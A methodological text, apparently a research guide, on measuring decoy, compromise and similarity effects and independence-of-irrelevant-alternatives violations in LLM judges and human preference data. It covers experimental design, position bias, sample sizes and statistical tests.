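A third response can most easily change the outcome when A and B are closely matched. The experimenter should test many pairs, keep those that split the judge about evenly, and collect new judgements of them as the baseline. Some pairs will have looked even only by chance, and later judgements of them will move back toward their true shares. If the test results were reused as the baseline, this shift would look like an effect of the third response. An LLM judge should also split about evenly in each presentation order, not just on average across the two.

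Each pair then needs six different third responses.

| Third response | Position | How to write it | Effect tested | Expected shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy for A | (7, 2) | Cut a paragraph from A and run the rest together | Attraction | Toward A |
| Decoy for B | (2, 7) | Drop a fact from B and make its sentences clumsier | Attraction | Toward B |
| Extreme beyond A | (10, 1) | Quote the regulations in full | Compromise | Toward A |
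| Extreme beyond B | (1, 10) | Answer in one simple line | Compromise | Toward B |
| Clone of A | (8, 3) | Reword A, keeping its facts, length and layout | Similarity | Toward B |
| Clone of B | (3, 8) | Reword B in the same way | Similarity | Toward A |

Each decoy is worse than its target on both qualities. If the experimenter only cut a paragraph from A, some readers would find the shorter version easier to read, and for them A would no longer dominate it. Making the decoy harder to read as well reduces this risk. It also keeps the two decoys comparable, because each loses some content and some clarity. In the 1982 experiment, decoys of this kind had a clear effect, though a smaller one than range decoys did.

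### Checking dominance in the text

Readers may not see the responses as the experimenter intended, so separate raters should check that A dominates its decoy. They should score each response for completeness and readability without seeing the others, which can change a rating. The decoy for A should score below A on both qualities and above B on completeness.

Average scores can hide disagreement, so raters should also answer three direct questions:

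- Which is more complete, A or the decoy?
- Which is easier to read, A or the decoy?
- Which is more complete, the decoy or B?

The decoy is asymmetrically dominated for a rater only if that rater gives the intended answer to all three questions. If 80% of raters give the intended answer to each question, as few as 40% may do so for all three. The experimenter should therefore report how many raters gave the intended answer to all three.

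Raters should also say which response they prefer overall. They should almost always prefer A to its decoy, but some should prefer the decoy to B. If raters always prefer B to the decoy, the pairwise explanation of attraction predicts no effect, and a null result would provide little evidence about what happens with a better decoy.

People who do these checks shouldn't take part in the main experiment, because comparing the qualities one by one could draw their attention to the dominance. An LLM judge can check the responses it will rank, using separate calls. It is also the right model to use, because the experiment depends on whether that judge can detect the dominance.

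Counting how often people choose the decoy is a weaker check. In the gambling experiment in *Gaze-dependent evidence accumulation predicts multi-alternative risky choice behaviour*, participants chose dominated decoys in only 2% of trials, which the researchers took as a sign that participants understood the dominance. But readers would also avoid a response that was worse than both A and B. Participants chose the extreme options in 27% of the compromise trials because the researchers had adjusted those options to be about as attractive as the original ones. A response that quotes every regulation needs a similar adjustment so that some readers would want it.

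### Orders and repeated sets

Two responses have two possible orders and three have six, so the pair and the six sets that add a third response make 38 prompts. An LLM judge should be given all of them, because position bias varies too much to predict. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026), a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters gave last place to the first response in the prompt 72.5% of the time in one task and 4% of the time in another. By contrast, in 15,000 rankings of five responses in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), a response's chance of being ranked first ranged from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on its position, close to the 20% expected without bias.

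The judge should also see every prompt at least twice, to measure how often it changes its verdict on an identical set (the noise floor). These repeats can't replace showing the responses in different orders. *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation* (2026) reports that averaging a judge's scores over shuffled orders made it more accurate, while averaging over repeats of one order gave little or no comparable benefit.

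Suppose a judge prefers A to B with probability p₁ in one set and p₂ in another. If the judgements are independent, then

reversals between sets − average reversals between repeats = (p₁ − p₂)².

The reversals between repeats are averaged over the two sets and then over prompts. For example, if the order of A and B reverses in 12% of comparisons between sets and 9% of comparisons between repeats, the excess is 3 percentage points. In that case, the third response typically changes the judge's probability of preferring A by about 17 percentage points (√0.03). A small excess can therefore come from fairly large changes, some of which may favour A and others B.

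In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave a judge identical prompts under different hidden labels, so the label could have no effect. With two calls per label, the usual calculation still gave a Qwen model a score of 0.041 for dependence on the prompt, where the true value was zero. Correcting for random variation between calls brought the estimate to −0.005. An experimenter could use the same control here by labelling one choice set as two conditions and checking that the analysis shows no difference between them.

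Setting the judge's temperature to zero, which makes it choose its most likely output, reduces the noise but can exaggerate or hide the effect of a third response. A judge that prefers A 52% of the time at normal temperature would always choose A at zero. A third response that lowered this preference to 48% would then seem to cause a complete reversal, while one that raised it to 95% would seem to have no effect. When Feng and colleagues lowered a Qwen model's temperature from 1 to 0, identical calls became much more consistent, but the verdicts depended almost five times as much on the prompt's wording.

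*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. If a judge answers with a single letter, the experimenter can read the probability of each letter directly, which removes sampling randomness without changing the judge's preferences. Otherwise, the experimenter needs repeated answers at the temperature the judge will normally use.

### Measuring the shift

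The judge should rank all the responses, because a ranking shows both the judge's first choice and the order of A and B. The experimenter can then calculate three measures.

**Relative share** is A's share of the first choices that go to A or B. Simonson and Tversky used this measure to study the compromise effect.

**Change in log-odds.** The log-odds of A over B are

L = ln[P(A first) / P(B first)].

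L is the natural log of the ratio of A's first choices to B's. If independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) holds, L is the same in both sets. If A's share of the first choices going to A or B rises from 50% to 55%, L rises by 0.20. Under the Bradley–Terry model, L is also the difference between the two responses' rewards, so the change in L shows how far the third response would shift that difference. L has no finite value when either A or B gets no first choices, which is common with consistent judges.

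**Order in full rankings** is the proportion of rankings that put A above B, including those that put the third response first. If judges' tastes differ but stay fixed, adding a response can't change this proportion, so it is the best main measure for attraction and compromise. When the third response is a clone, comparing this proportion with the relative share shows whether the clone only splits first choices or also changes how judges order A and B.

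Experimenters often combine the results from the two decoys into one share for "the target". Adding up the choices before calculating the share can create an effect where none exists. Suppose judges always prefer A to B by 70% to 30%. With A's decoy, 90 choices go to A or B, so the target gets 63. B's decoy is more popular, so only 60 choices go to A or B, and the target, now B, gets 18. The pooled share is 81 out of 150, or 54%. Averaging the two shares, 70% and 30%, gives 50%, which correctly shows no effect. *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making* (Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp, 2022) describes the pitfalls of a frequently used measure of context effects and proposes more robust ones.

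### Why two decoys are better than one

Adding a decoy to the pair also gives the judge more to read and may move A and B to different positions. Suppose that a third response of any kind makes judges less patient and lowers the share of the long answer, A, by 4 points, and that each decoy raises its target's share by 4 points.

| Choice set | A's share against B |
|---|---|
| A and B | 50% |
| A, B and the decoy for A | 50% |
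| A, B and the decoy for B | 42% |

An experimenter who used only A's decoy would find no attraction effect, and one who used only B's decoy would find an effect twice its true size. Comparing the set that includes A's decoy with the set that includes B's gives the true size, because the loss of patience affects both sets equally. The difference is 8 points, or 4 for each decoy.

Because of position bias, this comparison works best when the two decoys are about equally good. Bakshi and colleagues used scores from two of their judges to match the strength of their third responses, then ran the other two judges, which showed the same average shift. An experimenter can match two decoys using the overall preferences from the dominance check.

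Testing regularity still requires showing the pair by itself, because regularity fails if A's share of all first choices rises when the decoy is added. Comparing against the pair also shows whether one decoy accounts for most of the difference.

### How many judgements

For two groups of independent judgements, a standard formula gives the number needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

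The value 1.96 allows a 5% chance of a false positive, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, uses the same kind of approximation. To detect a move from 50% to 55%, the calculation is

n = 7.85 × (0.2500 + 0.2475) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,560 per condition.

If the two decoys move A's share by 5 points in opposite directions, the comparison is between 45% and 55% and needs only about 390 judgements per condition. Comparing relative shares takes slightly more, because judgements that put the decoy first don't count.

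These judgements must be independent, which repeated calls on one prompt are not, as GPT-4's near-certain choices among job candidates showed. Even if the judge's answers vary, 1,560 calls on the parking-fine question would show only how it judges that one pair, whose wording or topic may be unusual.

*GYROval* (2026), which tests the cultural values of language models, gives the usual formula for the loss of information:

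design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1).

Here n is the number of judgements per prompt, and ρ measures how alike those judgements are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than judgements of different prompts, and 1 if they are identical. If an experimenter makes 40 calls on each of 39 prompts and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 20.5, so the 1,560 calls give only as much information as about 76 independent judgements. The same problem affects published evaluations. In a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the shared passages made the standard error about three times as large.

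Using the same prompts in every condition recovers much of the lost precision, because a prompt that generally favours A does so in both conditions. Miller's formula for comparing two models on the same questions also works for comparing two choice sets:

prompts needed = 7.85 × (ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₂²/K) / δ².

K is the number of calls per prompt in each condition, and δ is the average shift to detect. The two σ² terms are the variances of repeated judgements of one prompt, and ω is the standard deviation of the true shift across prompts. The values below are for a shift of 5 points and the largest possible variance (σ² = 0.25).

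| Calls per prompt in each condition | Prompts if the shift varies by 10 points | Prompts if it varies by 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | 1,850 |
| 6 | 290 | 540 |
| 12 | 160 | 410 |
| 48 | 60 | 320 |

Twelve calls per prompt are enough to show each of the six orders twice. Making 48 calls instead only slightly reduces the number of prompts needed if the third response's effect varies a lot between prompts. An experimenter who doesn't know how much the effect varies should therefore plan for several hundred prompts.

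The analysis should treat each prompt as a unit. *evalci* does this by repeatedly drawing whole groups of related answers at random, instead of individual answers, to estimate uncertainty. According to *GYROval*, the usual standard errors for grouped data tend to be too small with fewer than about 50 groups, so an experiment with 20 prompts would be unreliable even with thousands of calls per prompt.

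When the judges are people, each participant should judge many topics but see each topic only once, so that they can't repeat an earlier answer. A small group can judge some sets again in a later session to measure the noise floor. The analysis has to allow for similarities between judgements by the same person and between judgements of the same prompt.

### When the third response gives new information

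A third response can give a judge a good reason to change its ranking of the other two. Suppose A says that drivers have 14 days to appeal, and the third response correctly says they have 28 and cites the rule. A judge that then ranks A below B is responding to a real mistake in A. The change still violates IIA if it alters the choice probabilities, but it is not a bias.

Decoys can be informative too, even when they contain no fact that A lacks. A reader who sees a long answer without a paragraph on late appeals may realise that A's paragraph is unusual and useful. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) proposes a model of choice in which attraction works like this, with the added dominated option supplying information that favours the option that dominates it.

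The experimenter can separate the effect of the information in the third response from its other effects by giving judges the same information in a short note. Some judges see A and B with the note, some with the third response, some with both, and some with neither. The following shares are invented.

| | A and B only | With the third response |
|---|---|---|
| Without the note | 50% | 38% |
| With the note (28 days to appeal) | 40% | 39% |

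The third response lowers A's share by 12 points when judges don't know the correct deadline, but by only 1 point when they already have it in a note. Almost all of the drop therefore comes from judges learning the deadline from the third response.

For the decoys, the note should list the points a good answer covers, including late appeals. The extreme response needs a longer note, because an answer at (10, 1) must contain facts that A leaves out. Such a note may also make judges care more about completeness, so the experimenter has to check that A and B are still closely matched when judges have it.

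A phantom decoy is one that judges can see but not choose. The experimenter could show A's decoy as a withdrawn answer and ask the judge to rank only A and B. If A still gains, seeing the decoy is enough to cause the effect. But a phantom gives the judge the same information as an ordinary decoy, so it can't replace the note.

### The pre-registered Jev study

The study of Jev by Rajput and colleagues used several of these controls, although Jev chose labels for texts rather than ranking responses. The researchers registered their hypotheses and fixed their materials and analysis before measuring anything. They used a separate run to identify the strongest wrong label for each of 2,500 texts, then measured how an added label changed the log-odds between the correct label and that wrong one. They analysed shifts only for the 647 texts where both labels had received at least 5% of the probability,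 so the results exclude the roughly three quarters of texts on which Jev was more certain.

Jev gave slightly different probabilities when it received the same input twice. To remove this noise, Rajput and colleagues calculated

y = (ΔL)² − (n₃² + n₂²) / 2,

where ΔL is the measured change in log-odds when the third label joins. The values n₃ and n₂ are the differences between two repeats of the three-label and two-label sets. Noise makes the square of ΔL too large on average, even when the label has no effect. Each squared difference between repeats contains twice the noise of one measurement, so half their sum is the amount to subtract. For example, if ΔL is 0.5, n₃ is 0.3 and n₂ is 0.1, then y is 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20. Individual values can be negative, but their average estimates the true squared shift.

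They also controlled for order by averaging two calls for every measurement, one with the correct label before the wrong one and one with the two reversed. They tested all six orders of the three labels, but the main analysis used only those in which the added label came last. This was the cautious choice because a paraphrase of the wrong label moved the log-odds by 0.57 when it came first and 0.36 when it came last.

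On the two main datasets, the typical shift was between 0.20 and 0.52 nats (units of log-odds), depending on the added label. A shift of 0.20 nats turns an even split into 55% to 45%, and a shift of 0.52 nats turns it into about 63% to 37%. The corresponding noise was between 0.15 and 0.17 nats. A separate model that scores each label independently showed shifts of only 0.01 to 0.03 nats, which suggests that the method doesn't create large shifts by itself. An experimenter studying responses could run the same check with a reward model that scores each response separately.

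These typical shifts ignore direction, and the average was often much smaller when direction was counted. Labels that resembled the correct one typically shifted the results for individual texts by 0.26 to 0.31 nats, but the average shift was close to zero because some texts moved toward the correct label and others away from it. An experimenter who looks only at the average can therefore conclude that a third response has no effect when its effects are large but inconsistent.

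When the added label was a paraphrase of the wrong one, the researchers compared Jev with Luce's rule and elimination by aspects. They calculated how much the log-odds of the correct label changed, both against the original wrong label alone and against that label and its paraphrase combined.

| Change in log-odds of the correct label | Luce's rule | Jev | Elimination by aspects |
|---|---|---|---|
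| Against the original wrong label | 0 | +0.37 | +0.69 |
| Against both wrong labels combined | −0.69 | −0.11 | 0 |

Jev was about halfway between the two models on one measure and much closer to elimination by aspects on the other. Neither model passed the test the researchers had set in advance. In a quarter of the texts, the paraphrase scored higher than the original wording, so Jev did not treat the two labels as perfect substitutes. Experiments that add a clone of a response also need to check whether the clone and the original are treated as perfect substitutes.

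Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each label reduced the shifts to less than 0.02 nats, but it also lowered accuracy by 8.7 percentage points, well over the researchers' limit of 2 points. With 128 labels, accuracy was 69% with separate questions and 85% with the original method. Ties between labels explain little of the loss. Seeing the labels together may help Jev tell them apart, in which case some dependence on the choice set comes with better answers. The same could be true when a judge compares responses.

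The study gives only limited evidence against an attraction effect, because a similar label isn't necessarily a dominated one. Rajput and colleagues chose similar labels by comparing a language model's numerical representations of the label names. They list tests of asymmetric dominance, compromise and regularity as future work.

### Adding more than one option

Khan, Tiwari and R (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, used nested sets to study larger numbers of options. They tested Laya, a small open model that assigns probabilities to labels much as Jev does. For each text, they put the wrong labels in random order and added them one at a time, so each larger set contained all the smaller ones. This avoids confusing the number of options with a change in which options are present.

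Each time the number of labels doubled, the correct label's raw score rose by 0.24 to 2.07 nats relative to that of a fixed wrong label. The researchers had predicted a decrease for the released version of Laya. They used raw scores because the software divides that version's scores by a number that depends on the length of the list, which would change the reported odds even if the model's scores stayed the same. The largest shifts came from a version whose scores the software always divides by 5, so 2.07 nats becomes about 0.41 nats in the probabilities that a user sees.

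Despite these shifts, pairwise answers predicted the winning label fairly well. The correct label beat every rival in separate pairwise questions about as often as it won the full list, with a difference of at most 4.7 percentage points. Pairwise answers predicted the probabilities much less well, with average errors of 9 to 23 points. A test that checks only whether the winner changes could therefore miss most of the effect of the choice set.

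Khan and colleagues didn't control how similar the added labels were to the existing ones, so their result could reflect similarity, the longer list, or both. Language models also wrote and labelled the texts, and all the tested model versions belong to one family. An experiment that goes from three responses to nine could use the same nested design, but should add decoys, clones and unrelated responses in separate sequences.

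## Testing existing preference data for set dependence

Researchers can look for set effects in existing preference data only if the same two responses appear in more than one choice set. Even then, a statistical test can show that the choices violate IIA without showing why.

### What each format can reveal

If annotators only compared pairs of responses, their choices can't show whether a third response would change how they order A and B, because they never saw A and B beside a third. This is true even if their choices form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

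Best-of-K data can't show set dependence if each prompt has only one fixed set of responses, because there is no other set to compare it with. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, give an example in which A gets 80% of the choices from a set of three, and B and C get 10% each. If IIA holds, annotators offered only A and B will choose A 89% of the time. Without that assumption, A's share in the pair could be anything, even 11%. Data from other prompts doesn't help because the responses are different, so any difference in choices could come from the prompt instead of the set.

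Full rankings of one set per prompt can't test for set dependence either. They can contradict Plackett–Luce, for instance if annotators who ranked C first disagree with the others about the order of A and B. But every annotator saw C, so the rankings don't show how they would have ordered A and B without it.

| Data | What they can show | What they can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs only | Cycles | Any effect of a third response |
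| One set of K per prompt | Choices or rankings within that set | Whether another set would change them |
| Several sets of one size that share a pair | Whether replacing C with D changes the ratio of A to B | Whether C helps A or D hurts it |
| Pairs, and larger sets that contain them | Violations of IIA and regularity | Why IIA fails |

The old WMT translation rankings partly fit the third row, because the same two systems appeared with many different rivals. But the sentence being translated usually changed along with the rivals, and pooling prompts can produce a misleading similarity effect, as it did in the experiment with related chatbots.

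### A model in which responses affect one another

The standard logit is another name for Luce's rule, with each response's strength written as the exponential of a fixed utility. Seshadri and colleagues extend it so that every other response in the set can shift a response's utility. In their context-dependent model, the probability of choosing response x from set S is

P(x | S) = exp(U(x, S)) / (sum of exp(U(y, S)) over all y in S),

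U(x, S) = sum of u(x, z) over every other response z in S.

The effect of z's presence on x's utility is u(x, z). A good response lowers the utility of whatever appears beside it, so the model has no separate term for quality. If each response lowers all its rivals' utilities by the same amount, the model reduces to the standard logit. It can depart from IIA when a response affects some rivals more than others.

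Suppose readers of the parking-fine answers split evenly between A and B, and adding a decoy, C, raises A's utility by 0.4 without changing B's. Readers then choose A e^0.4, or about 1.5, times as often as B. In the first two sets below that include C, its utility is 2 points lower than B's, and in the last it is only 0.5 points lower.

| Choice set | A | B | C | A's share against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
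| A and B | 50% | 50% | – | 50% |
| Weak C, no shift | 47% | 47% | 6% | 50% |
| Weak C, raises A by 0.4 | 57% | 38% | 5% | 60% |
| Stronger C, raises A by 0.4 | 48% | 32% | 20% | 60% |

The same 0.4 increase in A's utility violates regularity when few readers choose C, but not when a fifth of them do. Only differences in utility affect choices, so lowering both B and C by 0.4 would give the same shares as raising A. Under this model, we therefore can't use the shares to distinguish a decoy that makes A look better from one that makes the alternatives look worse.

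The model simplifies by adding up separate effects. In sets of four or more, two responses might together have an effect that neither has alone, which the model leaves out. With only three responses, the model can reproduce any choice shares.

### The likelihood-ratio test

To test IIA, a researcher fits both models to the same choices and compares how probable each makes the data:

D = 2 × (log-likelihood of the context model − log-likelihood of the standard logit).

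The context model always fits at least as well as the standard logit, which is a special case of it. If IIA holds and the sample is large, D follows a chi-squared distribution. Its degrees of freedom are the number of extra parameters in the context model, which is n(n − 2) for n responses if the data can determine all of them.

That proviso matters in small datasets. Suppose 400 readers split evenly between A and B, and another 400, who also see the weak decoy C, choose A 227 times, B 152 times and C 21 times. Then D is 7.7. These two sets allow only one comparison, between the two ratios of A to B, so there is one degree of freedom and the 5% threshold is 3.8. The shift is therefore significant. With n(n − 2) = 3 degrees of freedom, the threshold would be 7.8 and the shift would narrowly miss significance. With 100 readers per set, D would be about 1.9, which isn't significant under either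 threshold.

Seshadri and colleagues checked the test on simulated choices among six options, with 1,000 datasets of each kind. When IIA was true, the test rejected it slightly less than 5% of the time, as it should. It nearly always rejected IIA when IIA was false, even with fairly little data. They also tried a fully flexible model with separate utilities for every possible set, which has 129 parameters for six options, compared with 29 for the context model. The test based on this model often wrongly rejected IIA unless the dataset was large.

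They then applied the test to surveys of 5,029 commutes and 3,157 shopping trips around San Francisco, and strongly rejected IIA (p = 10⁻⁷). The context model also predicted unseen trips better than the standard logit did. But the context model describes a single chooser, and these surveys covered many travellers. Differences in their tastes can violate IIA without any set effect.

### Which choice sets the model needs

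Estimating every u(x, z) takes more varied data than testing IIA does. Seshadri and colleagues prove that choices from every set of one size and every set of another size are enough, unless the two sizes are pairs and the full set. With four responses, every pair and every set of three are therefore enough, but every pair and the set of four are not, because those choices give 9 independent shares and the model has 11 parameters. Those 9 shares would still allow a test of IIA, because the standard logit has only 3 parameters.

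Measuring how a third response changes the choice between A and B requires sets of more than one size. If every annotator sees three responses, the data can show that C and D affect the balance between A and B differently, but not how adding either one changes the balance found when A and B are shown alone.

Software can still produce an answer. A common remedy, ℓ2 regularization, penalises large parameters and so picks one solution from the many that fit equally well. Seshadri and colleagues work out which one it picks when the data contain only pairs. Suppose A beats C 90% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and A beats B 79% of the time, exactly as Bradley–Terry requires. By their formula, C raises A's utility by 0.67 relative to B's in the penalised model. The model would therefore predict that adding C nearly doubles the ratio of A choices to B choices, from 3.9 to 7.6, although no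 one was ever shown all three together. Context parameters fitted to pairwise data may help with prediction, but they don't measure a set effect.

### Bayesian tests with about 30 answers per set

Most prompts have too few judgements to test separately, so a practical test has to combine evidence across prompts. Corrêa, Sankagiri and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models*, built two such tests for a task in which people saw a photograph of a food and chose which of several other foods was most similar to it. The reference food corresponds to a prompt, because the strengths of options can be compared only when people judge them against the same reference.

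Their classical test fits one strength per option for each reference food, measures how far the observed choices are from the predicted ones, and adds up the mismatch across all the foods. The Bayesian version, a posterior predictive check, draws many plausible sets of strengths, simulates new choices from each, and counts how often the simulated mismatch is at least as large as the real one. If this rarely happens, a model with fixed strengths describes the data poorly.

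The simulations used 100 references, each with one set of four options and the four sets of three made by dropping one option. Each set had 30 answers, 15,000 in total. Each option's utility was then shifted at random in each set of three. The classical test typically rejected IIA once the standard deviation of these shifts reached about 0.2, and the Bayesian test once it reached about 0.3. Shifts of that size change the log-odds between two options by roughly 0.3 to 0.4, which is similar to the effect of the decoy that raised A by 0.4.

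Detecting an effect for a single reference was much harder. With a standard deviation of 0.8, the classical test clearly flagged only about 60 of the 100 references. The Bayesian test was even more conservative, but its model can also estimate the size of the shifts.

Corrêa and colleagues found violations of IIA in both of their real datasets. One had pairs of questions designed to produce set effects, and the other had randomly chosen foods, with at least 18 answers per question and 30 on average. The estimated standard deviation of the shifts was 0.29 in the designed questions and 0.21 in the random ones, compared with 0.05 in simulated data that satisfied IIA. Random sets can therefore produce noticeable effects, at least in judgements of similarity. Neither dataset involved preferences or model responses.

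These tests won't perform the same way on a dataset with one judgement per set, because each observed share would be either 0% or 100% and the chi-squared approximation behind the classical test would fail. A researcher would have to group many prompts by a shared property, such as whether C is a shortened copy of A, and test for a shift in a direction chosen in advance.

### Other reasons for IIA to fail

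Annotators with different but stable tastes can violate IIA, as the dog lovers and cat lovers did. Corrêa and colleagues tried to rule this out by measuring how surprising each participant's answers were, given everyone's pooled choices. They compared the gap between the most and least surprising participants with the gap expected if everyone had the same preferences. After they removed one outlier, the difference was not significant (p = 0.27), and they concluded that the population was fairly uniform.

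This check is better at finding a few unusual people than two large groups that disagree, and it can miss even a complete split. If half the participants always pick "dog" and the other half always pick "cat", each answer has a pooled probability of 50%, so everyone's answers are equally surprising and the gap is zero.

Stable tastes often make utilities correlated, so someone who likes one long answer tends to like another. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies a model in which each person's utilities come from a normal distribution with such correlations, and the person picks the response with the highest utility. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) fails in this model even though no response affects the utility of any other.

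Pairwise choices provably can't reveal the correlations between responses' utilities. In the simplest case, three responses, A, B and C, have the same average utility, so every pair splits 50–50 whatever the correlations are. But if A and C are almost perfectly correlated and B is independent of both, B gets about half the choices from the set of three. It would get a third if all three were independent and equally variable.

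They also describe best-of-three data as sufficient to recover the averages and correlations, but the proof uses the probabilities of full rankings of three. To calculate those from best-of-three choices, it needs pairwise choices as well:

P(C > A > B) = P(A over B) − P(A first of three).

Best-of-three choices alone give only two independent shares for each set of three responses, too few to determine the model's four free parameters. A dataset therefore needs either rankings of three responses or a mixture of pairwise and best-of-three choices.

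The formula also shows which violations stable tastes can't explain. With the weak decoy, A wins 50% of the pairs and 57% of the choices from three, so P(C > A > B) would have to be −7%. No mixture of fixed preferences can produce a negative probability, so this again shows that regularity has failed. With the stronger decoy, A gets 48%, so the formula gives 2%. In that case 20 of every 100 readers chose C, and stable tastes could explain the result if 18 of those 20 preferred B to A. Full rankings could settle whether they do, since fixed utilities leave the order of A and B unchanged when C is added.

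The evidence that modelling correlations improves predictions is modest. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues simulated preferences with equal averages and strong correlations. A model trained on three-way data predicted 79% of the remaining preferences correctly, compared with 50% for the standard logit. With real preferences for sushi, jokes and films, the gain over the logit was at most about 2 percentage points. The researchers did not test rankings of model responses.

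A single language model can also behave like a group with mixed tastes. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) repeatedly asked seven open-weight models to compare pairs of jokes, moral dilemmas, cities by population and isotopes by half-life. In one dilemma, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

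They tested whether ordinary noise around one ordering could explain such patterns. Under that assumption, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. In nearly all cases, the models broke this rule more than noise would explain, even when the prompt wording and the order of the items stayed the same. In most cases, a mixture of up to five consistent orderings predicted unseen pairs at least as well as one ordering. The gains were largest for the moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for the jokes and cities.

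Such a mixture would violate IIA if the model picked one of its orderings at random each time it judged a set. But Chawla and colleagues used only pairs, so they did not test the effect of adding a third option. They also acknowledge that correlated noise could look like several orderings, and that they have no independent evidence for the orderings they inferred. Some of these orderings look more like confusion than competing values. Two of DeepSeek-R1 14B's orderings ranked Denver third among 50 cities by population, while its main ordering ranked it 41st.

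### Ranked-choice training and neural context models

Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, train language models directly on best-of-set choices or on the top few places in a ranking, instead of splitting them into pairs. In the simplest version, the loss for a best-of-set choice is

−log[exp(r(winner)) / (sum of exp(r(y)) over all y in the set)],

where r is a reward derived from the language model's own probabilities. The loss contains every response in the set, but this version is the standard logit, so IIA still holds.

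Their other version starts from a central ranking and lowers a response's chance of winning for each rival ranked above it. Suppose each place down the ranking halves that chance. If A ranks directly above B, the ratio of A's chance to B's is 2 to 1. Adding C between them changes the ratio to 4 to 1, which violates IIA. But adding a decoy that ranks below both leaves the ratio at 2 to 1, so this version can't represent an attraction effect. It also satisfies regularity, because it uses a fixed distribution over rankings.

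Both versions assume that the set affects choices only through each response's reward, so a near copy of A and an unrelated response with the same reward must have the same effect. Tang and Feng report that their method consistently outperformed competing ones on two chatbot benchmarks with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The gain could come from using more of the annotators' feedback or from a better-behaved loss. It can't be evidence of attraction, because the method can't represent a decoy helping the response it resembles.

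Neural context models allow for set dependence. *DeepHalo*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), splits a response's utility into a base value, the effect of each other response, and the joint effects of several responses. It calculates these from the responses' features, so in principle it can learn from many prompts even if no response appears twice. The researcher can limit how many responses may interact.

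Zhang and colleagues interpret the signs of these terms. A positive effect of a dominated option on the one that dominates it is a decoy effect, a negative effect of a similar option is a similarity effect, and a positive joint effect of two extremes on the option between them is a compromise effect. To apply this to a dataset of responses, someone would still have to establish which responses are dominated, similar or extreme. They would also have to compare C's effect on A with its effect on B, because if C raises both utilities by the same amount, the ratio of A's and B's choice probabilities doesn't change.

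A flexible model can fit better for reasons unrelated to set effects, such as differences between annotators. To claim attraction from existing data, a researcher needs pairs of responses that appear in some sets with a decoy dominated only by the first response and in other sets with a decoy dominated only by the second. Preferences within each pair must also shift toward the response that dominates the decoy. Even that is weaker evidence than randomised decoys provide, because the responses may not have been grouped at random.

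### What a dataset has to record

Many datasets lose the information these tests need before publication. Tang and Feng point out that academic studies often score several responses to a prompt with a reward model and keep only the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. A dataset that might later be tested should keep the following for every judgement.

| Field | Why a test needs it |
|---|---|
| Every response shown, with an identifier that stays the same across sets | To find the same pair in different sets |
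| Display order | To separate the effect of a third response from position bias |
| Annotator, or the judge's exact version, prompt and settings | To compare choices by the same person or model |
| Repeated judgements of identical sets | To measure the noise floor |

The record of each set must include the responses nobody chose, because almost nobody chooses a good decoy. It should also include how the developer picked the responses. If weak third responses appear mostly with prompts where A is strong, A will seem to do better beside a decoy even if the decoy has no effect.

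An annotator's identifier can be an anonymous code, as long as it stays the same between sessions. A product name alone doesn't identify an LLM judge, because the provider can update the model behind it. Each repeated judgement needs its own label and timestamp, or data cleaning may delete it as a duplicate.
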